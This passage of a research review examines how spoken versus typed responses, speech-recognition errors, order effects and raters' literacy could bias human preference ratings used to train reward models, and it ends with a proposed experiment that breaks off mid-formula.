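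Levav and his collaborators later asked people to choose one of two colas, either by speaking or by pressing a button, and then taste it. The colas were identical, but people who had spoken their choice were more satisfied with it and more likely to think they were drinking a national brand. Noise-cancelling headphones removed the effect. A rater who names a winner aloud and then scores it could be affected similarly, though none of these studies tested this.

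Later research on food partly supports the original finding. In *How speaking versus writing to conversational agents shapes consumers' choice* (Schindler, Maiberger and colleagues, 2023), 152 people ordered snacks from a digital assistant. Those who spoke to it chose more indulgent snacks, and more of them, than those who typed.

Six studies by Annika Abell and colleagues seem to contradict Klesse's result. Food Ingredients First's *Food and tech* (2024) reports that ordering through kiosks, tablets and apps often led people to think less about their order and choose less healthy food. This conflicts with Klesse's result only if the people who ordered without a screen ordered aloud. They may not have, since *Digital food ordering drives increased indulgence and spending, study reveals* (2024) says that Abell's colleague Biswas still planned to examine ordering in person or by phone.

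People's spoken choices can also depend on whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In the five experiments in *From human to AI*, people chose more indulgent food when they ordered from voice AI than from human employees. Speech alone can't explain the difference, because people speak to employees too. A rater might likewise answer an automated caller differently from a human interviewer.

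Park, Han and Sela found a large effect of voice in *Splurging with Alexa*, but it probably came from hearing the options. They had 218 students order an iPad and decide whether to pay $9 more for delivery in two days instead of fourteen. Among voicebot users, 51.9% chose the faster delivery, compared with 23.8% of those typing to a chatbot with the same script and 23.2% of those using a web page. The voicebot users had heard the offer as well as spoken their reply. In another experiment, voicebot users recognized fewer of the prices afterwards than web users (1.35 correct answers against 2.47), but remembered the benefits equally well. Speaking to a human agent did not increase upgrades.

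In *Lay Rationalism in Speech and Writing* (Rodriguez-Cruz, 2023), 400 people either heard or read dilemmas, such as whether to take a cheap heart-shaped chocolate or a more expensive one shaped like a realistic cockroach. The format made no detectable difference to how often they followed reason over feeling. This preregistered experiment isn't evidence against Klesse, because it varied how people received the question, not how they replied.

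### Consistency and precision

Three experiments by Tavassoli and Fitzsimons (2006), reported in *Spoken and Typed Expressions of Repeated Attitudes*, come closer to what a rater does. They found that speaking or typing made no difference when people gave an opinion based on something presented to them, much as a rater does after reading or hearing two answers.

When people gave an opinion twice, their replies were more consistent if they spoke both times or typed both times. Using the same format also made their later choices more predictable. Data on confidence and recall suggested that people who kept the same format retrieved their earlier opinion, while people who switched worked out a new one.

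Developers sometimes check a rater's reliability by repeating an item. If the rater answers by clicking the first time and by speaking the second, any disagreement may come partly from the change in format. But agreement between two spoken answers doesn't necessarily show careful judgment, since the rater may just remember what they said.

Spoken replies also tend to be less exact. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (2015), Schober, Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 survey questions by text message or by voice, with a human or an automated interviewer. Text respondents rounded fewer numbers, gave more varied answers to a series of questions on the same scale, and disclosed more sensitive information. They also read the questions instead of hearing them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of speaking the reply.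 Disclosure matters less when raters are judging a model's answer rather than describing their own lives, although some harm judgments involve private experience.

Rounding would matter for PRISM-style scores. A slider can record 67 and 72, but someone scoring aloud out of 100 may well say "seventy" for both, which would turn a small but real difference into a tie. Asking directly which answer is better avoids this.

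### What carries over to ratings

The evidence on emotional language has little relevance to a rater who just says "the second one", because Berger and colleagues studied words that people chose freely, and such a short answer doesn't include words like "amazing" or "lousy". Their findings are more relevant to spoken explanations, which some rating projects in India collect.

In Klesse's experiments, people chose between a temptation and something they thought they ought to prefer. It's often hard to say which of two model answers is the tempting one. A flattering answer and a blunt one might create a similar conflict, as might an entertaining answer and an accurate one, but two sensible answers about cooked rice probably wouldn't. Klesse's participants were also choosing food for themselves, whereas many raters judge answers to someone else's question.

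Raters also have more time to think than someone ordering dessert. In the main experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, even readers spent more than a minute on each pair of answers. If a few moments of thought are enough to make speech resemble writing, much of the effect could disappear before the rater speaks.

Close decisions are the most likely exception. In an online experiment with 444 people, Schindler and colleagues measured interest in buying a tablet from Apple or from Acer, a much less popular brand. People who had spoken to a shopping agent were more interested in the Acer tablet than people who had typed (4.54 against 3.56 out of 7). Interest in the Apple tablet hardly differed (4.96 against 5.09). Speaking may matter more when people don't already have a strong preference.

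Asking raters to talk through their thoughts before they choose is riskier than asking them only to say their choice aloud. Schindler and colleagues showed 107 students descriptions of an action film and a documentary. The students sent a voice or text message with their thoughts about both films, received no reply, and then picked one to see. Of those who had recorded a message, 66% picked the action film, compared with 37% of those who had typed one. The students were choosing entertainment for themselves, but the order resembles a rating task in which the rater explains before deciding. Collecting the choice before the explanation would avoid the problem.

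### Spoken prompts get different answers

When someone speaks a prompt instead of typing it, the wording changes, and the model may then give a different answer. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message*, a review of research on speech and writing, attributes the change to people being able to speak almost as fast as they think and being unable to go back and edit a phrase. Speakers repeat themselves more and use fewer different words, while writers use longer words and more organized sentences. Speakers also include more personal experience and opinion, and they usually produce more words because writing the same thing takes longer.

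Someone might type "how long does cooked rice keep" but say "I made some rice on Sunday and it sat out for a bit, is it still all right to eat?" A model could reasonably answer the typed question with a general rule and the spoken one by telling the person to throw the rice away. A rater who prefers the answer to the spoken question may be responding to the extra details in the prompt. Speaking can also change what people ask about. The review cites research in which people searched for different, more interesting products when they spoke to a virtual assistant, apparently because speaking made them imagine an audience.

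Schindler and colleagues measured the change in wording. In their first experiment, 143 students in Germany told a booking agent what they wanted from a weekend in London, and about a third chose to speak rather than type. A text-analysis program scored the messages for analytic language from 1 to 100. Spoken messages averaged 41 and typed ones 66. The students then chose between a hotel with pleasant features, such as a view over the city, and one with practical features, such as a nearby subway station. Of the students who spoke, 56% chose the pleasant hotel, compared with 31% of those who typed.

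The students in the hotel experiment chose whether to speak, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment rules that out for the film experiment, where speech scored 31 and typing scored 57. Schindler and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that speakers focused on feelings. The scores leave this uncertain, because the program counts features such as articles and prepositions, and ordinary speech may score low whatever the topic. But the Evaluative Lexicon gave similar results for the film messages, which makes their interpretation more plausible.

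Speaking a request might also change how people judge the same answer. Schindler and colleagues had 191 students discuss three apartments with a housing agent, in speech or in writing, before choosing one. When the descriptions emphasized pleasant features, speakers were more satisfied with their choice than writers (5.88 against 5.32 out of 7). When the features were practical, speakers were less satisfied (5.13 against 5.92). The researchers think a choice feels easier when the format suits what is being chosen, though the evidence for that was clear only for the practical apartments. PRISM participants rated answers to their own prompts, so this effect could appear in a spoken version of the project, but it would not apply to raters who judge answers to a stranger's prompts.

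Voice users and text users will give different prompts and get different answers, so comparing their ratings can't show how speaking a rating affects it. The Voice Showdown arena avoids part of this problem because people speak their prompts whether they hear or read the answers. A cleaner test of the prompts would have one group of raters read the answers to both spoken and typed versions of the same requests. Dictation might fall between conversation and typing. Berger and colleagues suggest that people who dictate often speak slowly and pause between sentences, which could give them more time to deliberate than they have in conversation.

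### From a recording to a label

A click needs almost no interpretation, but a spoken rating has to pass through several pieces of software before it becomes a label. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) describe a voice agent that fills in forms by phone, which they are piloting in rural Maharashtra, India, to enrol low-income mothers in a health programme. A spoken rating could be processed in the same way, with software turning a remark such as "The first one, no, the second, because it tells me when to throw the rice away" into a label.

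1. Software detects that the rater has stopped talking. If it mistakes a hesitation for the end, it may keep only "the first one".
2. A speech recognizer turns the recording into text.
3. A language model extracts the verdict from the text. Here it has to notice that the rater changed their mind.
4. Fixed rules check that the verdict is one of the allowed options. If it isn't, the system asks again.
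5. The software stores the verdict with the prompt and the two answers.

The fourth step catches fewer mistakes in a rating than in a form. FormBharo can reject a phone number that doesn't have ten digits, but if a recognizer turns "second" into "first", the result is still a valid verdict. If one verdict in ten were swapped at random, a preference of 73 to 27 would reach the reward model as 68 to 32.

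When repeated attempts fail to get a valid reply from a caller, FormBharo skips the question if it is optional and ends the call if it is required. In a rating project, this would lose more judgments from people who have noisy homes or accents that the recognizer handles badly. The remaining labels could look clean but underrepresent those people.

Recognition is still poor in some of the settings where voice would be most useful. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested ten systems on 10,934 recordings, made on mobile phones by Indian farmers and the advisers who work with them. They compared each transcript with one made by a person. The usual measure is the word error rate:

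WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said.

| Language | Recordings | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4,626 | 16.2% |
| Telugu | 4,075 | 33.2% |
| Odia | 2,233 | 35.1% |

OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 125.6% on Odia. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Even with the best system for each language, a project that collects spoken comments across India would lose more of what Odia speakers said than of what Hindi speakers said.

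The error rate doesn't measure how much meaning is lost. If a rater says "the second answer is not safe" and the system writes "now" for "not", one word in six is wrong. That rate is close to the best Hindi result, but the harm judgment is reversed. Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore calculated a second rate that weights important farming terms up to four times as heavily. On Odia, a system from the Indian company Sarvam AI had an ordinary error rate of 35.8% and a weighted rate of 43.3%, so it did worse on those terms. On Telugu, its ordinary rate was higher, at 46.5%, but its weighted rate was lower, at 32.5%. For ratings, a similar measure would give extra weight to words such as "first", "second", "not" and "safe".

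The error rate can also make recognition look worse than it is. When Dalmia and colleagues tested five recognizers on Hindi recordings, the ordinary error rates ranged from 83% to 101%. After a language model discarded differences that kept the meaning or sounded nearly the same, the rates fell to between 5.5% and 12.7%.

Background talk is a separate problem, and it was the most common fault in the farmers' recordings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a word error rate of 53.5% on the Hindi recordings when its transcript included everyone, and 18.5% when the researchers kept only the main speaker. In a shared home, a relative might say which answer they like while the rater is thinking. Software that isolates the main speaker would help if it identifies the right person.

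Dalmia and colleagues also measured how much these errors matter by the end of a call. Five women recorded replies in Hindi, some with background noise or far from the microphone, and the researchers combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in 99.7% of the form's fields correctly with perfect transcripts and 93.0% with transcripts from the recognizer Scribe v2. With the same recognizer, GLM-5.1's score fell from 99.6% to 58.7%, the largest drop in the test. The form included names and phone numbers, which are harder to recognize than a choice between two answers, but a real rater might be harder to understand than someone recording a prepared reply.

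Spoken prompts can go wrong in the same way. In one error from the farmers' recordings, the Hindi word for wheat, *gehun*, became *gaon*, which means village. A model that receives the wrong word may write a good answer to the wrong question. A rater who reads the transcript might reward that answer, while a rater who hears the recording would mark it down. Keeping the recording makes it possible to find such cases later.

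### Speaking or pressing a key

People who can't read can give ratings by pressing phone keys instead of speaking. A recorded voice can ask them to press 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second. The phone registers the key directly, which avoids transcription errors.

Dalmia and colleagues cite two older studies that compared speech with keys. Patel and colleagues (2010) found that users preferred keys to low-quality speech recognition. Sherwani and colleagues (2009) found that both literate and less literate users completed significantly more tasks with a carefully designed speech interface than with an equivalent key-based one. These results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes, preference and task completion, with speech interfaces of different quality. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the farmers' recordings show that its quality still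 depends heavily on the language and the surroundings.

Both studies also involved using a phone service, which can require several steps and many possible inputs. Choosing between two answers takes only two keys, so the keypad's main weakness matters less. A keypad is harder to use if raters have to remember a different key for each of several answers or types of harm. Keys also can't record why someone preferred an answer.

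People also differ in whether they find speaking convenient. When Schindler and colleagues let people choose, only about a third spoke to the agent, among both the German students and the online participants in the tablet experiment. These people could type easily, and someone who struggles to read might choose differently. A project that lets raters choose would probably lose fewer of them, but the speakers and the key-pressers would then be different groups of people, which could explain any difference in their judgments. If all raters gave their verdicts by key and their reasons by speech, the labels would stay comparable and people could still explain themselves without writing.

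## Literacy, and rating questions read aloud

A rater who chooses by pressing a phone key still has to understand both answers. Someone who reads poorly may take in less of a written answer, or judge it by other features. Recordings remove the need to read, but the rater has to remember what they heard. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from patients, survey respondents and people who label comments for pay. No published experiment appears to have compared how stronger and weaker readers judge the same model outputs when they read them and when they hear them.

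### How weak reading could change a judgment

Suppose a weak reader compares the two answers about cooked rice, and the warning about bacteria is in the last sentence of the longer one. They may stop before they reach it. If they do reach it, working out the word "bacteria" may take so much effort that they forget what the shorter answer said. They still have to choose, so they may judge by what they can see without reading closely, such as length, a neat list, or familiar words.

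A little evidence supports the first step, in which raters miss part of the text. In *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge*, a randomized trial, every highly educated patient who received a plain-language letter reported reading it in detail, compared with 86% of those with little education. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and it relies on patients admitting that they skimmed. The letters were about the patients' own health, whereas raters have less reason to finish reading an answer to a stranger's question.

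*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* cites theories in which reading comprehension depends on both reading skill and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If hard wording uses up working memory, easier wording should improve understanding. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,563 people and 31 texts in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. Participants read either an original text or a version that Google's Gemini had simplified while trying to keep all the information, then answered multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. The gain was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text. These results pool all participants, so they can't show whether weaker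 readers gained more.

Simpler wording doesn't always help. *The Readability Study*, another randomized trial, tested the same health information written at four school-grade reading levels, with little else changed. The level made no significant difference to participants' knowledge, their trust or how easy they found the text. People with low health literacy, meaning a limited ability to understand and use health information, knew about as much whichever version they read. Perhaps the original text was already easy enough, since participants in all four groups found their version fairly easy to read. Guidroz's largest gain came from simplifying research articles, which are much harder to read.

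Only indirect evidence supports the last step, in which raters rely on surface features in place of content. Guidroz's participants were more confident when they read simplified text, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, which are not among the subjects where the researchers highlight gains in accuracy. A rater who feels they have understood an answer might well score it higher, whether or not they have.

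In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 48 participants, mostly young adults, read older people's requests for technology support, along with versions that a language model had rephrased. Participants with lower digital literacy reported larger gains in understanding from the rephrased versions. Those with higher digital literacy were slightly more likely to understand the originals but felt less confident about them.

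Layout may not help much either. In *Real Learner Data Matters* (2024), some deaf and hard-of-hearing learners struggled to find the key information in a chatbot's long replies, even though the chatbot used bold type, bullet points and numbering. The study didn't ask them to rate the replies, so it doesn't show whether people who can't follow a well-formatted answer still score it highly. None of these experiments tested whether weaker readers have a stronger length bias, which would matter more for a reward model.

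### Choosing between simple and complex text

One study asked stronger and weaker readers for something close to a preference judgment. In *Patient Preferences for Level of Health Literacy in Apps for Chronic Disease*, Goodyear, Toral-Garcia and colleagues (2019) measured the health literacy of 155 people aged 40 to 82, then offered them pairs of texts with the same content, written for American third, sixth or eighth grade (roughly ages 8, 11 and 13). People with lower health literacy preferred the third-grade texts, and people with higher health literacy preferred harder ones. Preference was also related to schooling, but not to age, gender or race.

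The finding probably also applies to pairs of model answers that differ mainly in how hard they are to read, although the texts in the study were not model outputs. The two groups would pick different answers, and neither would be wrong.

A survey on summaries of medical research seems to show otherwise. *Optimizing Readability and Format of Plain Language Summaries for Medical Research Articles* found that, among the written formats, people of all education levels most often preferred medium complexity, suited to readers aged 14 to 17. But about half the respondents had a university degree, and the survey compared them by education, whereas Goodyear and colleagues tested health literacy. A comparison by education could easily miss a preference that depends on reading skill.

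In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, patients gave ChatGPT's simplified versions of five kinds of medical report higher scores than the originals on nearly every question. The study compared a model's text with a clinician's, and the scores combine patients of all reading levels.

*Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) describes a system that replies to health misinformation in language suited to the reader's health literacy. Recruiting enough people at each literacy level was too expensive, so the researchers instructed language models to play readers of each level and score the replies. They checked the scores against those of human raters, who first took a short health literacy survey. Simulated readers may be good enough for comparing versions of a system, but they can't reveal habits of weak readers that nobody has recorded.

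### What labelling studies find about schooling

Studies of annotators (people who label text for a dataset) are larger, but they record schooling rather than reading ability, and most of the text they use was written by people rather than AI models.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, selected 3,968 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks. Each comment had labels from at least six people with no education beyond high school and at least six with more. The researchers trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels and 20 more on a mixture of the two. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of the comments it flags that are attacks. A perfect score is 1.

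| Whose labels trained the classifier | Tested on labels from people with high school or less | Tested on labels from people with more schooling | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Mixed | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.850 |

Classifiers trained on labels from people with less schooling did better on every test than those trained on labels from people with more schooling, even at predicting the more-schooled group's own labels. This is evidence against the idea that people with less schooling label carelessly. Agreement within the two groups was also about equal, with alphas of 0.49 and 0.48.

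The better classifiers caught more attacks with about the same rate of false alarms on harmless comments. Perhaps people with less schooling marked more comments as attacks, which gave the classifiers more examples to learn from. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) offers some support. In a related set of Wikipedia comments, people without a bachelor's degree called 15.2% toxic, compared with 12.6% for people with one.

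Language could explain part of that difference. Native English speakers called 16.9% of the comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%, a gap about twice as large as the one for education. If the non-native speakers on the platform also had more schooling, some of the apparent effect of schooling would be an effect of language. Al Kuwatly and colleagues analysed each trait separately and did not adjust for language, age, income or culture. They report a very small p-value for schooling (1.4 × 10⁻⁷), but it comes from comparing batches of 20 training runs, so they could have made it smaller by training more classifiers without recruiting more annotators.

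Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, adjusted for gender, race and age, but not for income or first language. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 Prolific users that matched the US population on sex, age and race. The table compares people with degrees to people whose education ended at high school.

| Task | People | College degree | Graduate degree |
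|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments, from 1 to 5 | 262 | −0.015 (p = 0.51) | +0.052 (p = 0.07) |
| Politeness of work emails, from 1 to 5 | 506 | −0.145 (p < 0.001) | −0.135 (p < 0.001) |
| Reading comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 459 | +0.027 (p = 0.07) | +0.060 (p = 0.001) |

Education had no clear effect on judgments of offensiveness. People with college degrees rated the same emails slightly less polite than people with a high school education did. When other participants rewrote emails to make them more polite, the average score rose from 2.8 to 3.6, which is more than five times the gap between the two education groups. Pei and Jurgens attribute the gap to social status, not reading ability.

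The p-values for politeness are also too small. Each person rated 50 emails, but the analysis accounts only for differences between emails, not between raters, so it treats 50 scores from one generous person as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a fifth of the leftover variation comes from differences between raters, the standard error should be about 3.3 times larger (the square root of 1 + 49 × 0.2). The college gap would then be 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 9.4, which is still unlikely to be chance but is much weaker evidence.

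The comprehension task comes closest to testing literacy. People read a passage and highlighted the answer to a question, and the score measured how well the highlighted words matched the right ones. People with graduate degrees scored slightly higher. But annotators often highlighted more words than necessary, which lowers the score even if they understood the passage. Everyone in the sample also read well enough to work on Prolific.

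*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) later reused both datasets to test whether language models' labels match those of some groups of people better than others. On the Wikipedia comments, education did not significantly predict agreement with the models. Disagreement among the human annotators mattered more. But the analysis only separates 1,980 college-educated annotators from 911 others, most of whom could presumably read well.

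The large datasets of ratings on model outputs have the same gap. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) lists what two of them record about their participants, and neither list includes a reading test. The list for Community Alignment, whose English conversations come from 1,220 people in India and the United States, includes education. The list for PRISM also includes education, along with English proficiency and familiarity with language models.

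### Why schooling is a poor proxy

Years of schooling don't show how well someone reads now. Taple, Griffith and Wolf (2019), in *Interview Administration of PROMIS Depression and Anxiety Short Forms*, report both schooling and literacy for 888 patients aged 55 to 74 in Chicago. Each patient took a test of reading and number skills based on medical documents and instructions.

| | Limited health literacy | Adequate health literacy |
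|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 179 | 83 |
| More than high school | 105 | 521 |

Guessing these patients' literacy from their schooling would put 188 of them, about one in five, in the wrong group. Seventeen of those with limited health literacy had graduate degrees.

Because of such errors, small rating differences by schooling, like those in POPQUORN, could hide larger differences by literacy. In this sample, 68% of people with a high-school education or less had limited health literacy, compared with 17% of the rest. If limited literacy lowered a rating by one point and schooling had no effect of its own, the two schooling groups' average ratings would differ by only about half a point.

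Using schooling to measure literacy can also make literacy seem to have an effect when it has none, because schooling is correlated with income, age and culture. Testing literacy directly doesn't solve this. In the Chicago sample, 76% of people with limited health literacy were Black and 61% of those with adequate health literacy were white, and Pei and Jurgens found that Black and white annotators score the same text differently. Dalmia and colleagues note that in India more than half the women in the poorest fifth of households cannot read at all, so comparing readers with non-readers there partly means comparing richer people with poorer ones.

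A person's schooling also doesn't show which languages they can read. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), researchers recruited evaluators through academic networks, so most had presumably spent many years in education. The seven Fongbe evaluators' ratings of their own skills in the language, which is spoken in Benin, averaged 4.71 out of 5 for listening but only 3.00 for reading and 2.00 for writing. The six Hausa evaluators averaged 4.67 for listening, 4.00 for reading and 3.50 for writing. Schools in Nigeria and Niger teach people to read Hausa, while few people get formal teaching in written Fongbe. A project collecting ratings in a language like Fongbe needs to test whether its raters can read it, however educated they are.

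### Digital skill

Digital literacy affects how much work an annotator gets through. *SANTLR* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a web tool that speakers of Thai, Hindi, Kinyarwanda and Sinhala used to transcribe and record speech. People with high computer literacy worked much faster, and the others needed more instructions. The paper gives no figures for this, and speed isn't a measure of quality. But if a project pays for a fixed number of hours, its faster annotators will supply more of the labels.

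Reading questions aloud doesn't remove this difficulty. *Usability of the Turkish Translation of the Dutch Talking Touch Screen Questionnaire* tested a tablet questionnaire that speaks its questions to physical therapy patients. The participants, who had a Turkish background, were less able to complete it than people in an earlier study of the Dutch version. The Turkish group also had less schooling, lower health literacy and less experience with tablets, so the study can't show which of these differences explains the result. Some felt they would not manage the questionnaire no matter what the designers improved.

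### Option order, on cards and by ear

Survey researchers have studied how questions are delivered for much longer than AI developers have. One of their concerns is that people sometimes favour the first option they read or hear (a primacy effect) and sometimes the last (a recency effect).

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, studied a question in which American interviewers showed respondents a printed card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked them to choose the three they considered most desirable. About two thirds saw the list in one order and the rest saw it reversed.

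| Quality | Chose it when it was near the top | Chose it when it was near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Has good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is a good student | 16.4% | 6.5% |

This is a strong primacy effect. Krosnick and Alwin argue that readers think harder about the early options and stop once they have found some that are good enough. The effect was stronger among people with no more than a high-school education and a low score on a ten-word vocabulary test. The researchers combined the two measures, so their result can't separate the effect of schooling from that of vocabulary. They also left out the 8.3% of respondents who gave incomplete answers. Those people had less schooling and smaller vocabularies, so the study may understate the effect among the weakest readers.

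Krosnick and Alwin predicted that people would tend to choose later options when an interviewer reads the options aloud. They reasoned that the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and that the last one gets the most attention because the interviewer pauses after it. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested this prediction with 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each experiment offered two options and reversed their order for about half the respondents. Hearing an option last made respondents significantly more likely to choose it (a recency effect) in 19.2% of the experiments, while hearing it first did so (a primacy effect) in only 1.8%.

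On average, people were 2.19 percentage points more likely to choose an option when they heard it last than when they heard it first. If two options are otherwise equal, the last one therefore gets 51.1% of choices. Schooling mattered mainly on difficult questions, which increased this recency effect most among the least educated. The effect was also larger for questions that made people wait for all the options before forming a judgment, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

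Asking a rater "Which answer is better, the first or the second?" has most of the features that increased recency in the telephone surveys. Raters can't decide until they have heard both answers. The options are full sentences, they aren't simple opposites, and they may come after many earlier questions. Listeners in the PRISM experiment showed no more recency than readers, but they could replay the answers, and all the participants could read. Recency could be stronger among raters with little schooling who hear each answer once.

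The survey findings also complicate a comparison of readers with listeners, because the same person may favour the first option when reading a list and the last when hearing it. If a project always presents model A before model B, switching from text to audio could reverse the result even though nobody's opinion has changed. Randomizing the order of the models prevents that.

### Agreeing, scoring and choosing

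Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is generally stronger among people with less schooling. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, so hearing the statement clearly doesn't prevent acquiescence. A wish to please the interviewer may increase it.

A project can measure acquiescence among its raters by asking half of them whether they agree that answer A is better and the other half whether they agree that answer B is better. If 60% agree with the first statement and 55% with the second, at least 15% would have agreed with both. Without such a check, acquiescence can be mistaken for opinion. Raters with less schooling might seem to find every answer more helpful than other raters do when the statement is "This answer is helpful", and more dangerous when it is "This answer is dangerous". Asking which answer is better avoids the problem, although the order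 of the answers then matters more.

Raters need skill with numbers to give scores out of 10 or 100, and hearing a recording of the question doesn't give them that skill. A rater may easily say that the second answer is better but have no clear idea how a 60 differs from a 70. In Taple's study, patients averaged 43 out of 50 on the reading part of the test and 33 out of 50 on the number part. The two parts may not be equally hard, but their scores correlated at only 0.60, so some people who read fairly well struggle with numbers.

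Pictures use neither words nor numbers, so they may help people who have trouble with written forms. According to *Developing a protocol for adapting multimedia patient-reported outcomes measures*, patients with low literacy may leave a written questionnaire blank or give answers that don't match their experience, and some are too embarrassed to ask for help. But pictures can be ambiguous. For example, a rater might choose a smiling face for a wrong answer because it was friendly.

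Paired choices look like the safest option for raters with little schooling. Goodyear's participants, including those with low health literacy, had clear preferences between pairs of texts. But Goodyear and colleagues did not also ask for scores, so their study shows that paired choices can work, not that they work better than scores. A fair test would have the same raters with little schooling use a number scale, a picture scale and paired choices, then repeat all three a week later to see which gave the most consistent judgments.

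### Does reading everything aloud remove the problem?

If weak reading were the only obstacle, people with limited and adequate literacy should respond alike when everything is read aloud. Taple and colleagues tested something close to this by having an interviewer read patients 15 statements about depression and anxiety, such as "I felt nervous", and asking how often each had been true in the past week. They then checked whether people with the same overall level of depression or anxiety answered any of the statements differently depending on their health literacy.

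Taple and colleagues found six statements for which the answers of people with limited health literacy were less closely related to the condition being measured. The effect on total scores was negligible. They suspect that "depressed" is an uncommon word with several meanings. They also point out that "I found it hard to focus on anything other than my anxiety" is long and asks people to think about their own thoughts. Hearing such statements doesn't make them easier to interpret. Asking raters whether an answer is "harmless" could cause similar trouble. Nobody in the study read the statements for themselves, so we can't tell from it how much the interviewer helped.

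*The Effectiveness of Health Animations in Audiences With Different Health Literacy Levels* (Meppelink, van Weert and colleagues, 2015) compared speech with text directly. In the study, 231 Dutch adults aged 55 or over received the same 450-word message about bowel cancer screening, either spoken or written, with either still pictures or animations. They then answered recall questions worth up to 28 points in total and rated the message from 1 to 7.

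| Version | Recall, low health literacy | Recall, high health literacy | Rating, low health literacy | Rating, high health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, still pictures | 9.6 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Written, animation | 8.7 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Spoken, still pictures | 9.6 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Spoken, animation | 13.2 | 15.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Across both kinds of picture, people with low health literacy remembered more when they listened than when they read (11.4 points against 9.1) and liked the message more (6.20 against 5.75). Both differences were significant. People with high health literacy showed no significant difference on either measure, and Meppelink and colleagues conclude that only people with low health literacy benefit from speech.

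That goes further than the data. Speech raised recall by 2.3 points in the low group and 0.9 in the high group, but the published standard errors imply that the difference between those gains is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. *The effectiveness of video animations as information tools for patients*, a systematic review, reports that another study found format made no difference to knowledge at any level of health literacy.

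The still-picture versions are more relevant to ratings, because a model's answer seldom comes with an animation. People with low health literacy remembered no more of the spoken version than of the written one, but they rated it 0.4 points higher. With only 52 people in this comparison, the difference in ratings could be due to chance. If it is real, reading an answer aloud could lead weak readers to rate it higher without helping them understand it.

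The study may also have underestimated what weak readers remembered, because participants had to type their answers to the recall questions. Meppelink and colleagues measured literacy by asking people to pick the meanings of medical terms, which depends on knowledge as well as reading. They acknowledge that they did not test reading ability.

Raters have to remember more when they listen than when they read. At the speed of the original voice in the PRISM experiment, an average-length answer from that dataset lasts 34 seconds. Some of OpenAI's raters ranked nine answers at a time. A rater listening to nine answers of that length would spend about five minutes hearing them before ranking them, and would also have to remember the rule about truthfulness and helpfulness. A replay button would help only the raters who used it, and few of Meppelink's participants replayed anything.

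Reading questions aloud therefore lets people take part who otherwise couldn't, but it probably replaces some of their difficulty with reading with difficulty remembering what they heard. It works well for two short answers and a simple question, but less well with each extra answer or instruction. It may also work less well for older raters, since older people tend to show larger order effects in telephone interviews.

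### An experiment to separate reading from memory

Measuring how much each problem matters would take an experiment on ratings of model outputs that varies both the raters' literacy and the format (spoken or written). It would need three groups who speak the same language well: people who can't read it, people who read it slowly and people who read it fluently.

Researchers should test raters' reading directly. *Validation of a Short Form for Health Literacy Assessment* (Slesinger, Yost and colleagues, 2020) describes a ten-question test that people take on a talking touch screen. The test covers health information, so a rating project would need to adapt it. Researchers should also record raters' schooling, income, age, first language, digital literacy and working memory so they can adjust for these factors.

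Each rater would judge 20 pairs of model answers. Slow and fluent readers would read ten pairs and hear ten, with the pairs they heard and the order of the answers chosen at random. People who can't read would hear all 20. Everyone would hear the prompt and the rating question, so only the answers would vary between text and audio. Half of each group would say aloud which answer was better, and the other half would tap one of two large coloured buttons. Each person would reply in only one way, because switching could make their judgments less consistent.

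Broukhim and colleagues have released recordings of both answers from all 3,113 PRISM conversations that had no assigned theme. These would provide plenty of material in English. Models wrote those answers to be read on a screen, so the researchers should add some written for listening.

In ten of the pairs, one answer would contain a serious mistake, such as advice to keep cooked rice for two weeks. The mistake would come near the beginning in half these pairs and near the end in the rest. After each choice, a recorded multiple-choice question would check whether the rater had taken in the sentence with the mistake. Open-ended questions would work less well, since Guidroz and colleagues found in a pilot study that many people typed answers too short to show what they had understood.

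For slow and fluent readers, the main analysis would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L + c × H + d × (L × H)

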